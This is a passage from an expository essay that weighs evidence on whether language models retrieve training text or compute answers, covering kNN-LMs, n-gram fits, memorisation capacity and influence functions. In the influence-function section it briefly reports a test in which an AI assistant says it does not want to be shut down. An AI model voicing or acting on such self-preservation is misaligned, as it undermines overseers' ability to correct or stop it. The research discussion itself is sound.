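| GSM8K: arithmetic word problems | 45.72 | 44.28 | 45.63 |

The search usually helped a little on pattern-matching tasks, though not on RTE, and mostly hurt on reasoning tasks. Many of the reasoning losses were under a percentage point, so it is safer to conclude that the search did not help than that it did serious harm. Some of the gains may be accidental. Searching textbooks raised Llama-2-7B's score on film reviews from 79.74 to 82.55, but when Geng and colleagues inspected a review that the search had helped to classify, the retrieved passages were unrelated to it.

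The individual errors are more informative than the averages. One HotpotQA question asks which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. Without retrieval, the model correctly answered Don S. Davis. The kNN-LM answered Michael Shanks, because its neighbours came from passages about *Stargate* and supplied the names of its other actors. Each retrieved passage matched one part of the question, and the voting rule cannot require a name to satisfy both.

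Another question lists three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets, and asks for the total. The model alone correctly answered 11, while the kNN-LM answered 10. The search found sentences in which a number came next, including one about scheduling that ended "with a total completion time of", but getting the right number requires counting the instruments.

Geng and colleagues tested whether the search was failing to find the answers by building datastores that included the test questions, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbours. The score rose from 25.14 to only 49.85 on HotpotQA, and from 23.64 to only 46.40 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, it rose from 55.80 to 95.60.

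Geng and colleagues rightly conclude that poor retrieval cannot explain all the failures, but their test is weaker evidence about reasoning than it might seem. Copying an answer from the datastore requires no reasoning, and incorrect neighbours can outvote a correct one. Their λ was also no higher than 0.3 in the main experiments, so the model's own wrong answer could often win even when all the neighbours agreed on the right one. Raising λ would not improve results with the ordinary search, however. When they tuned λ on labelled examples from HotpotQA and OpenBookQA, using the Wiki datastore, the best value was close to zero.

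These models are small by 2026 standards, and Geng and colleagues caution that larger models or datastores might behave differently. Outsiders cannot easily run the same test on the strongest commercial models, because building a kNN-LM requires access to the model's hidden states.

### Networks that imitate a search

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 keep the neighbours' predictions but drop the datastore. *Memory Decoder* (2025) trains a small network to produce the distribution that a search would have produced, then mixes its predictions with those of a larger model. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) describes a training loss with two parts: the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's distribution and the neighbours', and the usual next-token loss, which stops the network from straying too far from the text. *MLP Memory* (2025) does something similar with a network that reads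 the larger model's hidden states.

These systems support the functional reading in one respect, by showing that a network can learn to approximate the output of a search without storing any documents. An ordinary model could in principle have learned to do the same. But the designers had to train the network specifically for this task and add it to an existing model, which would have been largely unnecessary if ordinary training reliably produced this behaviour.

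*Nonparametric Masked Language Modeling* (2022) comes closer to pure retrieval. Its system fills in blanks by matching them against stored text. The paper describes this as an extreme version of the kNN approach, because the system does not mix in an ordinary model's distribution and has no output layer with a fixed vocabulary. The system still depends on a trained network to turn text into vectors that can be usefully compared.

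### Where the similarity comes from

A kNN-LM fails the no-borrowing test mainly because of its keys. Khandelwal and colleagues took the keys from the last of their model's 16 blocks, after attention and before the feed-forward layer, so every context passed through 15 complete blocks and half of the sixteenth before the search began. The search is an alternative to the final feed-forward layer and the output layer, but it doesn't explain the rest of the computation.

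Simpler measures of similarity help much less. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed in an n-gram model instead of the search, perplexity improved by only about 0.2. In the rugby passage, the last three words were "impact on the", which also appear in training passages about a sports competition and a series of games. An n-gram model that uses only those three words cannot distinguish the relevant passage from the others, whereas the search gave nearly all its weight to a passage about the same rugby tour.

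Word overlap over a longer stretch can be more useful. Drozdov and colleagues adjusted λ according to how similar the best neighbour was to the current context. This lowered perplexity to 15.50 when they measured similarity with hidden states, and to 15.54 when they measured it by the words shared in the last 32 tokens, giving rarer words more weight. Word overlap was therefore almost as good as hidden states for judging when the search would help. But in both cases the neighbours had already been found using the model's hidden states.

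Khandelwal and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion than the retrieval account. They point out that any English speaker knows "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" lead to almost the same next words, even without knowing any of the titles. They suggest that learning which contexts are alike may be easier than predicting what follows. If so, most of a model's contribution to prediction could be placing similar contexts close together, and a vote among neighbours could provide much of the rest.

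The question about musical instruments shows the limit of that division of labour. The vote would favour 11 only if the closest stored contexts were followed by 11, whatever their subject. For this to work with new lists of instruments, the arrangement of contexts would have to reflect the total, so the model would need to count the instruments before the search began.

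## How far word statistics and word similarity predict a model's output

To predict what follows "the tired", an n-gram model finds every place where those two words occur in a body of text and works out how often each word came next:

P(next word | context) = count(context, then next word) / count(context)

This is the simplest form of similarity search, because it treats two contexts as similar only if they end in the same words. The counts come directly from the text, so a description of a language model that uses only these counts passes the no-borrowing test, whereas one that uses a kNN-LM does not.

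### Predicting from the longest match

Older n-gram models rarely used runs of more than five words, because the tables of counts become enormous. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, estimate that a table of five-token runs for 1.4 trillion tokens of text would fill 28 terabytes. Instead of a table, their program uses an index that lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the text, and counts what followed it there. All copies of a phrase are next to each other in the index, so the program only has to find the first and the last.

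They built the index from the Pile, a public collection of training text, after removing documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. This left 360 billion tokens. They took 50 held-out documents from each part of the collection and counted a prediction as correct if it gave the true next token a probability above one half. The longest-match method was correct for 47 per cent of tokens, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model built from the same text. Accuracy rose above 75 per cent when the match was at least 15 tokens long, but such long matches were unusual. Half of all predictions used six or fewer tokens of context.

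These figures compare the counts with human writing, so they show how predictable ordinary text is but not how a model predicts it. Liu and colleagues also had several models continue the first 50 tokens of the same documents, and the counts matched the models' text about as often as human text. When the models always chose their most probable token, the matches were longer than in human writing, and they grew slightly longer with larger models. This favours the retrieval account a little, since it suggests that larger models reuse more existing wording.

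A second experiment supports it less. GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was trained on the Pile, yet mixing in counts from the Pile lowered its perplexity on held-out text from 6.51 to 5.85. For the much larger Llama-2 70B, perplexity fell from 4.65 to 4.20. As with the kNN-LM, these gains mean that the models' probabilities differed from the search's. Khandelwal and colleagues had gained much less from an n-gram model, but they used a text about 3,500 times smaller. The counts and the models also succeed on different tokens, as the counts still predicted the true token correctly more than 20 per cent of the time when Llama-2 gave it very little probability.

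Accuracy on each kind of token is more informative than the average. Liu and colleagues found that longest-match counts are good at completing long words such as "hippopotamus", stock phrases such as "born in", and names that have already begun, but poor at predicting the first token of a name. For example, after "educated at Tr", the counts predict "inity College". Here "Tr" already gives most of the information about the college, so a method could get every later token of the name right without any record of where the person studied.

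### Rules chosen after the model has answered

A longest match can be too strict. The word that follows "the tired dog" may depend very little on "tired", but a search for that phrase ignores every instance of "the brown dog". In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) of Google DeepMind loosens the match with rules that, for each recent token, either keep it, drop it, or replace it with a blank that any token can fill.

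Take the context "the very tired dog" and the rule "keep, drop, blank, keep". It keeps "the", drops "very", blanks out "tired" and keeps "dog", so it looks for "the ___ dog" in the training text and counts what came next. Here is that rule beside two others, with invented counts:

| Rule | Pattern it looks for | Times found | barked | ran | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all four tokens | the very tired dog | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
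| Keep, drop, blank, keep | the ___ dog | 200 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Keep only the last token | dog | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Suppose the language model gives the three words probabilities of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35. Nguyen compares distributions by variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. The distances here are 0.65, 0.10 and 0.20, so "keep, drop, blank, keep" is the best rule. Because it ranks "barked" first, as the model does, the prediction counts as a match.

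But the choice of rule depends on the model's output, and one of the rules could have matched whichever word the model ranked highest. If the model had given the three words probabilities of 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80, the first rule would have been closest and would have matched on "slept". With 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15, the third rule would have matched on "ran".

Nguyen tested up to 378 such rules, which look back at most seven tokens. He trained a model with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and compared it with the rules on 100 held-out stories. He repeated the test with a model of 1.4 billion weights trained on Wikipedia. The percentages show how often the chosen rule and the model had the same top token:

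| Method | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed back-off: always use the longest match | 56.7 | 43.9 |
| Best rule that keeps an unbroken run of recent tokens | 65.6 | 52.8 |
| Best rule that may also drop tokens | 71.1 | 58.3 |
| Best of all the rules, including blanks | 78.0 | 65.0 |

With a different measure of distance, the last row rises to 79 and 68 per cent.

Comparing the first two rows gives a rough estimate of how much hindsight adds. Both methods use the same patterns: the last token, the last two tokens, and so on up to seven. Fixed back-off uses the longest pattern that occurs in the training text, while the second method picks whichever comes closest to the model's answer. Choosing the pattern in hindsight alone adds about nine percentage points in each column. The rest of the gain comes from both better patterns and more chances to match, and the table does not show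 how much each contributes.

Nguyen points out that a set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its own token a probability of 1, would always match the model's top choice but reveal nothing about the model. He answers this objection reasonably by showing that the distance between the rule's distribution and the model's also shrinks as he adds rules. On the stories, it falls from 0.466 with fixed back-off to 0.274 with the best of all the rules. The rules are still far from a full description, since a distance of 0.274 means that one would have to move 27 per cent of the probability from some tokens to others to turn the rule's distribution into the model's. On Wikipedia the figure is 39 per cent.

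### Describing and explaining

Nguyen claims only to describe the model. By his definition, a description needs a rule that fits each prediction once the prediction is known, whereas an explanation gives reasons and lets us know in advance when a particular rule will fit. He calls the first part of the problem form and the second selection. His rules give a simple form for many predictions, but they don't show when each rule will fit.

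In the dog example, somebody with all the rules and counts would still have to run the model to find out whether it would choose "barked", "ran" or "slept". The best-rule figures therefore fail the no-borrowing test, even though every count comes from the training text, because they use the model's own output to select the rule. The fixed back-off figures, 56.7 and 43.9 per cent, pass. A defender of the retrieval account who quotes 78 per cent needs to supply a method for choosing the rule beforehand, and that method would be part of the description.

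As a step towards an explanation, Nguyen trained five copies of the model on the same stories in different orders. When the copies gave similar predictions for a context, some n-gram rule usually fitted those predictions well, even if the context was rare in the training text. Similar predictions are thus a sign that a rule will fit, but they don't identify the rule, and checking for them requires several trained models. Nguyen suggests treating predictions that differ between copies as noise. This is a guess, because predictions might also differ on hard problems that only some of the copies had learned to solve.

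He also doubts that rules about particular tokens could describe the best current models. He writes that a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics calls for a "high-level conceptual understanding of language". He speculates that larger models may apply similar rules to categories of words instead of single words. The retrieval account would have much better support if somebody found a compact set of such rules and a way to choose among them without running the model. But the method of choosing might be complicated enough to count as a procedure itself, and then the two-level view would fit it just as well.

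### Short patterns come before long ones

As language models train, their predictions come to resemble n-gram statistics in a regular order, from shorter n-grams to longer ones. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined 1,418 snapshots of models at different points in pretraining. They correlated the probability that each snapshot gave to a word with the word's overall frequency and with its probability under 2-gram to 5-gram models. The correlation with frequency peaked first, then the correlation with 2-grams, and so on towards 5-grams. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

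Nguyen saw the same thing with his rules. His model first grew closer to rules that use up to four tokens of context and later moved away from them, while it kept getting closer to rules that use six or seven. When he trained a larger model for ten passes over the same stories, it eventually became worse at predicting from short contexts, even in text it had trained on. He takes this to mean that memorised passages were displacing short patterns in the model.

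The order does not seem to depend on attention. Michaelov and colleagues also trained Mamba and RWKV models, which carry a running summary of the text forward instead of comparing every token with earlier ones. These models went through the same phases, although they were small (130 and 169 million weights) and trained only briefly. The order probably comes from the training task, because learning common words is the easiest and quickest way to lower the loss, and each longer pattern occurs less often than the shorter ones inside it.

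Defenders of either account could have predicted this move from short runs to long ones, because a system would make it whether it was learning to find better matches or developing something other than counting. The model's behavior after the 5-gram stage is more informative, and Michaelov and colleagues examine it in a second experiment.

### Frequency, word runs and similarity together

The second experiment is the source of a striking claim, that three simple quantities explain "up to 98%" of the variance in what language models predict. Michaelov and colleagues fitted this equation to each snapshot:

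log p(model) ≈ a + b₁·log(frequency) + b₂·log p(5-gram) + b₃·(similarity to context)

The left side is the log-probability that the model gave to the actual next word. When a run of five words did not occur in the training text, they used the probability from the last four words multiplied by 0.4, and repeated this for shorter runs as needed. For example, if the first run they found was three words long and gave a probability of 0.10, the estimate would be 0.10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.016. For similarity, they used separately trained word embeddings and measured the angle between the word's vector and the average vector of the words before it. Only the four fitted numbers on the right side, a, b₁, b₂ and b₃, come from the language model. These numbers worked almost as well on tens of thousands of words not used in the fitting, so this study involves far less hindsight than choosing a new rule for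 every token.

The fit was best early in training, when it explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance, depending on the model. Word frequency also had its greatest influence then. At this stage a network has learned little except which words are common, so it is easy to describe. The fit then fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion weights and fell furthest in the largest model, which had 12 billion. Even in that model, it never explained less than half of the variance after the first few steps of training.

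Explaining half of the variance is a good result for an equation with three quantities, but it leaves large errors in individual predictions. Suppose a model's log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3. If the equation explains 50 per cent of the variance, its typical error is 3 × √0.5, or about 2.1, which puts the estimated probability off by a factor of about eight. At 98 per cent, the typical error would be 3 × √0.02, or about 0.4, which is a factor of about 1.5.

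The larger models also improved relative to the smaller ones on standard benchmarks while the fit declined. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the larger models' predictions by then probably reflected more complex cues. The timing supports this but doesn't show what those cues are. They could include sequences of more than five words, as well as anything that resembles reasoning.

The experiment's restrictions on its test sentences probably make the equation fit better than it would on all text. Each test word had to be a single token in every model's vocabulary, which excludes most rare words, and the sentences could contain no capital letters after the first word, which excludes nearly all names. The equation also predicts only the probability of the word that occurred, so it could fit well and still be wrong about every alternative. Some correlation is unavoidable, because even a system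 that worked out every next word from a perfect understanding of the subject would give high probabilities to common continuations, which are usually right.

Similarity helped predict the output even after the equation had accounted for frequency and 5-grams, and its effect lasted throughout training. Michaelov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that BERT, a model that fills in missing words, was more likely to complete "I want to become a ..." with "pilot" when the word "airplane" came before the sentence. They also cite evidence that larger models are still prone to choosing words that are common after a phrase, or close in meaning to the context, when the sentence calls for something else. Kambhampati's account of approximate retrieval predicts errors of this kind.

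It is easy to see why training would lead a model to use similarity, because it makes up for missing counts. Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, let a rare word borrow from words with similar embeddings, so that the text after "big" helps to predict what follows "enormous". They prove that a suitable blend of the two sets of counts has an expected error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, of at most about

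min( (d − 1)/2n, Δ )

where d is the number of possible next words, n is the number of times the rare word occurs, and Δ is how far its true distribution lies from that of its neighbour. With d = 1,000 and Δ = 0.01, a word that occurs 10,000 times has a limit of 0.05 from its own counts, so it does better to borrow. At a million occurrences its own counts bring the limit down to 0.0005, and the neighbour is no longer needed.

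On Wikipedia text, this borrowing lowered the perplexity of models that look back only one word. Balasundaram and colleagues were trying to improve word-count models and did not compare them with a large language model's output. Their result shows that word similarity helps predict the next word, but not how much of a transformer's prediction comes from it.

### What agreement on ordinary text leaves open

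Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so an average over all of them is a poor measure of performance on the few hard ones. In the sentence "The train covers 240 kilometres in 3 hours, so its average speed is 80 kilometres per hour", word counts could supply nearly everything after "so", including the unit, and only "80" requires division. A description that matched a model on every token except "80" would score about 95 per cent on the sentence but miss the answer. None of the three studies scores such tokens separately, so it is an inference that the mismatches include the tokens on which reasoning depends. Longest-match counts also have trouble with the first token of a name, which supports this inference.

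The inference has limits, because the mismatches may not involve reasoning. Some may be noise, and others may come from copying, as when a story brings back a character whose name last appeared thirty tokens earlier. An induction head can find that name, which is too far back for a rule that looks only at the previous seven tokens.

Even a description that agreed with the model fairly often would produce quite different text. If it picked the model's top token 78 per cent of the time, and its misses fell at random, it would reproduce a whole 20-token sentence less than 1 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues warn that mixing longest-match counts into a model may harm the text it generates, even though it improves perplexity, because the counts sometimes favour a completely irrelevant token and the text then goes off topic.

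Models also use far more context than any of these methods. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) measured how well four models with 1 to 8 billion weights predicted web text when given more of the preceding document. The predictions kept improving up to about 10,000 characters of context, or roughly 2,000 tokens, whereas seven tokens cover only about 34 characters. With longer contexts, the models were almost certain about a larger share of the tokens, an effect the researchers did not see from local rules of spelling and grammar. In the one model they trained themselves, predictions from short contexts approached their final quality early in training, while predictions from long contexts improved slowly.

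An n-gram model can't use a context that long, but the retrieval account could still explain some of the improvement. A long passage reveals its subject, its style and the names in it, any of which would help a search for similar text. Scheibner and colleagues consider a version of this idea in which the whole passage shares a hidden topic and each local group of words depends on that topic. Because the improvement showed no sign of levelling off for web text, they calculate that the words would have to be very predictable once the topic was known, with less than half a bit of uncertainty per character. The idea could still be right, but only if the "topic" were much more specific than a subject heading.

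It is also uncertain how well these results apply to current assistants. Model size made little difference within the range Nguyen tested. After one pass of training on the stories, a model with 160 million weights agreed with the best rule 77.9 per cent of the time and one with 1.4 billion weights agreed 78.2 per cent of the time, although the larger model predicted the stories better. Michaelov and colleagues found that their equation fit larger models less well, but their largest model had 12 billion weights, which is small by 2026 standards.

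Post-training may matter more than size, since both of these studies used models that had only learned to predict text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that training on instructions can change a model's probabilities considerably. When three pretrained models and their instruction-trained versions were sampled repeatedly to see how closely they reproduced set distributions, the instruction-trained versions were further from the target by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.34 in variational distance. More training on ordinary text and code did not have this effect on one of the models. The paper did not test n-grams, but its results are a good reason not to assume that an equation fitted to a pretrained model will also fit the assistant built from it.

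It is unclear which text to count for a model trained by reinforcement learning. The model's own answers during training helped shape its probabilities, and counts from the web would leave them out.

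## What a trained model keeps of its training text

A kNN-LM keeps its training text in a datastore, while an ordinary model keeps only its weights. A theorem from 2020 seems to show that these weights amount to a store of examples that the model compares with each prompt. If so, the retrieval account could still be right about ordinary models.

### A prediction as a sum over training examples

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, considers any network trained by gradient descent. He proves that if the training steps are infinitely small, the trained network's output for an input x is

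y(x) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

- The sum runs over all the training examples xᵢ.
- K(x, xᵢ), the path kernel, scores how similar x is to a training example.
- aᵢ measures how strongly, and in which direction, training had to correct the output on that example, averaged over the whole of training.
- b is the output that the network gave for x before training.

The path kernel itself is

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

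Here ∇y(x) is the gradient, which lists, for each weight, how much the output for x would change if that weight changed slightly. The product of two gradients is large when the same small changes to the weights move both outputs in the same direction. The integral adds up this product over the course of training.

In the proof, each training example pushes the weights along its own gradient at every moment of training, by an amount that depends on the error on that example. This push changes the output for x to the extent that the example's gradient overlaps with the gradient of that output. Adding up these changes over all examples and the whole of training gives the formula.

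Kernel machines are models that predict with a weighted sum of similarities. Domingos says this method "simply memorizes the data" and compares new inputs with it. He concludes that a network's weights are a superposition of its training examples, with all the examples stored on top of one another. He also doubts the common view that deep learning discovers new representations. If he is right about both, his argument is the best mathematical support for the functional reading.

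### What the kernel contains

The mathematics is sound, but "memorizes and compares" suggests that the way of comparing is fixed, and the path kernel changes as the network learns. A very small network shows how. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and has three weights:

y = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)

Multiplying the gradients for two inputs gives

(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂)(u₁x₁′ + u₂x₂′) + v²(x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)

Suppose u₁ and u₂ start at 0, v starts at 1, and the two inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both terms are 0, the first because the u's are 0 and the second because 1 − 1 = 0, so the network treats the inputs as unrelated. Then suppose the correct output depends only on x₁, and training raises u₁ to 2 while u₂ stays at 0. The first term becomes 2 × 2 = 4 and the second stays 0. The inputs now count as similar because the network has learned to ignore x₂. The similarity measure contains what the network learned,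 so it can't replace an account of that learning.

The kernel does stay fixed in an infinitely wide network with suitable starting weights and learning rates. Guo, He and Morel (2026) explain in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* that each weight in such a network barely moves during training, so the kernel stays as it was at the random start, before training on any data. Domingos's description fits this case well. Real networks have finite width, and their kernels change with the data. Guo and colleagues note that the best real networks outperform the matching fixed kernels by a wide margin, so a good part of their ability seems to come from the change.

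In a true kernel machine the numbers aᵢ are constants, but in Domingos's formula they depend on the input x, as he says himself. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023) argue in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* that his result is a collection of kernel machines, with no single kernel to study. They also found that the steps used in real training are too large for his approximation to be accurate. Their own version follows the actual steps and is exact for classifiers trained with the usual loss. They computed it for small image-recognition networks.

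Even the exact version fails the no-borrowing test, because scoring how similar a prompt is to a training example requires the network's gradients for both at every step of training. Getting those gradients means running every earlier version of the network on the prompt, which takes far more computation than running the finished model once.

Guo and colleagues nevertheless defend a form of the retrieval account. They extend the formula to training methods in common use, such as Adam, and show that it holds for the network's expected output. In their view, training stores information in a changing space of features, and the network predicts by retrieving and combining that information. This view is more careful than "it memorises" because it accounts for changes in the features. However, their proofs assume smoother networks than many in use, and their experiments are on simple examples.

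The formula cannot settle the dispute because it would apply equally to a network that had learned long multiplication, such as Malach's. It shows how much each training example contributed to an output, but like Golden's matrices, it does not show what kind of system produced that output.

### How much text fits in the weights

A model's weights add up the effects of its training examples, and the sum does not preserve each example separately. Domingos considers it an advantage that the weights take up the same space no matter how many examples they combine, but this also means that a model trained on enough text must lose most of that text's detail.

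Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much a model can memorise. They define a model's memorisation of a text as the number of bits the model saves when used to compress the text, minus the number a good general model of the language would save. For example, a model that can do arithmetic may predict the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without having memorised them.

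To rule out general knowledge altogether, the researchers trained small models on random strings, where knowing one string doesn't help to predict another. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and each string 704 bits. As they added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights stopped at about 25 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings. Across the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

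The 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and one can estimate how much of that text it could hold. Geng and colleagues measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text at 9.70. Text with that perplexity takes about 3.3 bits per token (log₂ 9.70) to store, even when the model's predictions are used to compress it.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per weight | 28.8 billion bits (3.6 gigabytes) |
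| Capacity for each training token | 0.002 bits |
| Storage needed for each token | 3.3 bits |
| Tokens that would fit | About 9 billion, or 0.06% of the training text |

The figure of 3.6 bits per weight comes from models with at most 20 million weights and is not universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per weight in a similar experiment with random labels. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact figure. Even if all 32 bits of every weight stored only text, the model would have just 0.017 bits per token, about half of one per cent of what is needed. Duplicated pages reduce the need, but they would have to reduce it nearly 200-fold for the text to fit.

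Llama 3 therefore cannot be searching a complete copy of its training text, however its weights encode it. The retrieval account could still be right if the model needs only the gist of each passage. In Morris and colleagues' experiments with real text, small models memorised individual passages until they were full. When trained on more text than they could hold, they memorised individual passages less and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues mention the theory that a full model has to save space by sharing information between passages. The shared information could be a method of calculation, but it could also be a writing style or a list of common phrases, so the result is compatible with either account.

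### Passages that models can recite

Space for 9 billion tokens is tiny compared with the training text, but it would hold about 44,000 books of 200,000 tokens each, so it is unsurprising that models can recite some texts at length. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers got two whole books, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*, almost word for word out of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. They tried only fourteen books, so the result doesn't show how often this would work for books in general.

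Researchers usually test for recitation by giving a model 50 tokens of a training document and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly, as *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes. *Quantifying memorization across neural language models*, by Carlini and others, found that memorisation increases with model size, prompt length and how often a passage occurs in training, according to a summary in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025).

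A model can match a passage it has not memorised, because some text is easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, therefore compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have seen. They gave OLMo 2 32B, whose training text is public, 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training text and 5,000 from entries written after its training ended. When the model always chose its most probable token, it completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54 per cent of the training passages, compared with an expected 1.84 per cent for unseen passages. For 50 tokens the figures were 0.74 and 0.04 per cent, so matches of that length were rare, but nearly all of them were real memorisation.

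Well-known books are very different from the average Wikipedia entry. Cooper and colleagues split four books from the training text of Llama 3.1 70B into overlapping passages and calculated the probability that the model would continue each one correctly for 50 tokens. They did the same for a later book by the same author, published after the model's training, and removed anything in it that quoted older text. A passage counted as memorised if its probability was higher than that of any passage in the later book. The last column shows how much still counted when the required probability was 100,000 times higher:

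| Book | Memorised | Memorised by the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

They found almost no memorisation of the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* counts as "memorised" here if the model's probability of producing it is at least about 10⁻²¹, even if the model could not recite it in practice. A passage of 50 tokens reaches that threshold if the model gives each correct token a probability of about 0.38 on average. A model with a perplexity of 10 would give a typical passage of that length a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁰, so training has clearly left a trace of the book. But one would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to be fairly sure of extracting a passage at the threshold. Within 100,000 attempts, which Cooper and colleagues consider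 realistic, only 12.3 per cent of the book would come out word for word.

Morris and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. When they removed all duplicates and trained on enough text, their models completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, and they attributed every remaining success to generalisation. Cooper and colleagues reply that a negative result from one test can't discredit positive results from another that has a proper baseline. They also suspect that some of the text that others treated as unseen had near-copies in the training data. The two findings are easier to reconcile than this exchange suggests, because people can extract little of a passage that occurs once in a huge collection but may be able to extract a great deal of a bestseller that is quoted all over the web.

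The retrieval account is nearly right for text that a model can recite, since the model is continuing a passage it stored. But recited text is a small part of what models write, and recitation is no reason to think that the same mechanism produces answers that are not in the training text. Researchers have therefore tried to trace individual answers to the training documents that contributed to them.

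### Influence functions

The direct way to find out whether a document mattered is to remove it, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. Nobody can afford to do this for each of billions of documents. An influence function, a tool that deep learning borrowed from statistics, estimates the result without retraining. The estimated effect of adding a document on the log-probability of an answer is

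influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L

∇L is the gradient of the loss on the document, and training on the document would push the weights in the opposite direction. The matrix H describes how sharply the loss on the whole training text rises as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions that would sharply raise the loss on other documents. ∇f is how much the log-probability of the answer changes with each weight.

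Suppose a model has only two weights, and adding the document would change them by 0.2 and −0.1 after the correction. If the log-probability of the answer rises by 3 per unit increase in the first weight and by 1 per unit increase in the second, the influence is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. Adding the document would then make the answer e⁰·⁵, or about 1.65, times as probable. Without H, this is much the same gradient comparison as in the path kernel, but made only once, at the end of training.

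H is far too large to compute for a language model. Grosse, Bae and colleagues approximated it for models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They report that influence was spread over many passages, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorising a few sources. This counts against the prediction that each answer depends on a few similar passages.

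The kind of similarity also changed with the size of the model. In one test, an AI assistant says that it does not want to be shut down and would like to continue existing. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its subject. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the model with 52 billion weights, the top two passages shared a theme with the answer but hardly any wording. The first was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal asks its crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert.

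One of their results fits the retrieval account better. A passage had a significant influence only if the phrases related to the prompt came before the phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, its influence fell almost to zero. We would expect this if the model had learned which phrases follow which, since a model that had learned the fact itself should benefit from either order.

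Grosse and colleagues expect their method to miss events such as the formation of a complex circuit, because it estimates the effect of small changes near the finished weights. They also acknowledge that they searched only part of the training text, considered only the feed-forward layers and left out post-training.

### Documents behind facts and documents behind methods

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the same approximation to compare factual and reasoning questions. They sampled 5 million documents from the training text of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and ranked the documents by their influence on each model's answers. They used 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line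 through two points, or simple equations.

| What the influential documents contained | 7 billion weights | 35 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions: the answer, in the top 500 | 55% of questions | 30% |
| Reasoning questions: the answer, in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope questions: the method, in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The documents that influenced the model's answers to the slope questions included a JavaScript function that computes (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1) and a multiple-choice question about the same formula. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the questions used different numbers. For factual questions, the influential documents mostly differed from one question to the next.

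Ruis and colleagues tested whether the slope questions shared influence only because they look alike. They repeated the analysis with questions that looked similar but needed no calculation, and the shared influence mostly disappeared. They also checked whether the answers to the reasoning questions were missing from the sample. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents that contained the answer to one of the steps but did not rank among the top 500.

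A page about slopes doesn't contain the answer to a question about two new points, though a defender of the retrieval account could correctly call it "similar text". The model has to put the new numbers into the formula and calculate, and a description limited to similarity and continuation leaves this out. The result fits the procedure account and the two-level view equally well.

Ruis and colleagues consider whether the models might instead rely on rare documents missing from their sample, which held about 2.5 billion tokens, a small part of the training text. They think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, especially since the documents they found were so relevant. For the larger model, the top documents accounted for a greater share of the total influence on reasoning questions than on factual ones, although one might expect facts to depend on fewer sources. The researchers suggest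 that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, but say the result could be noise. They chose tasks on which the models scored at least 80 per cent, and they do not claim that models never retrieve the answer to a reasoning question.

### How far to trust the tracing

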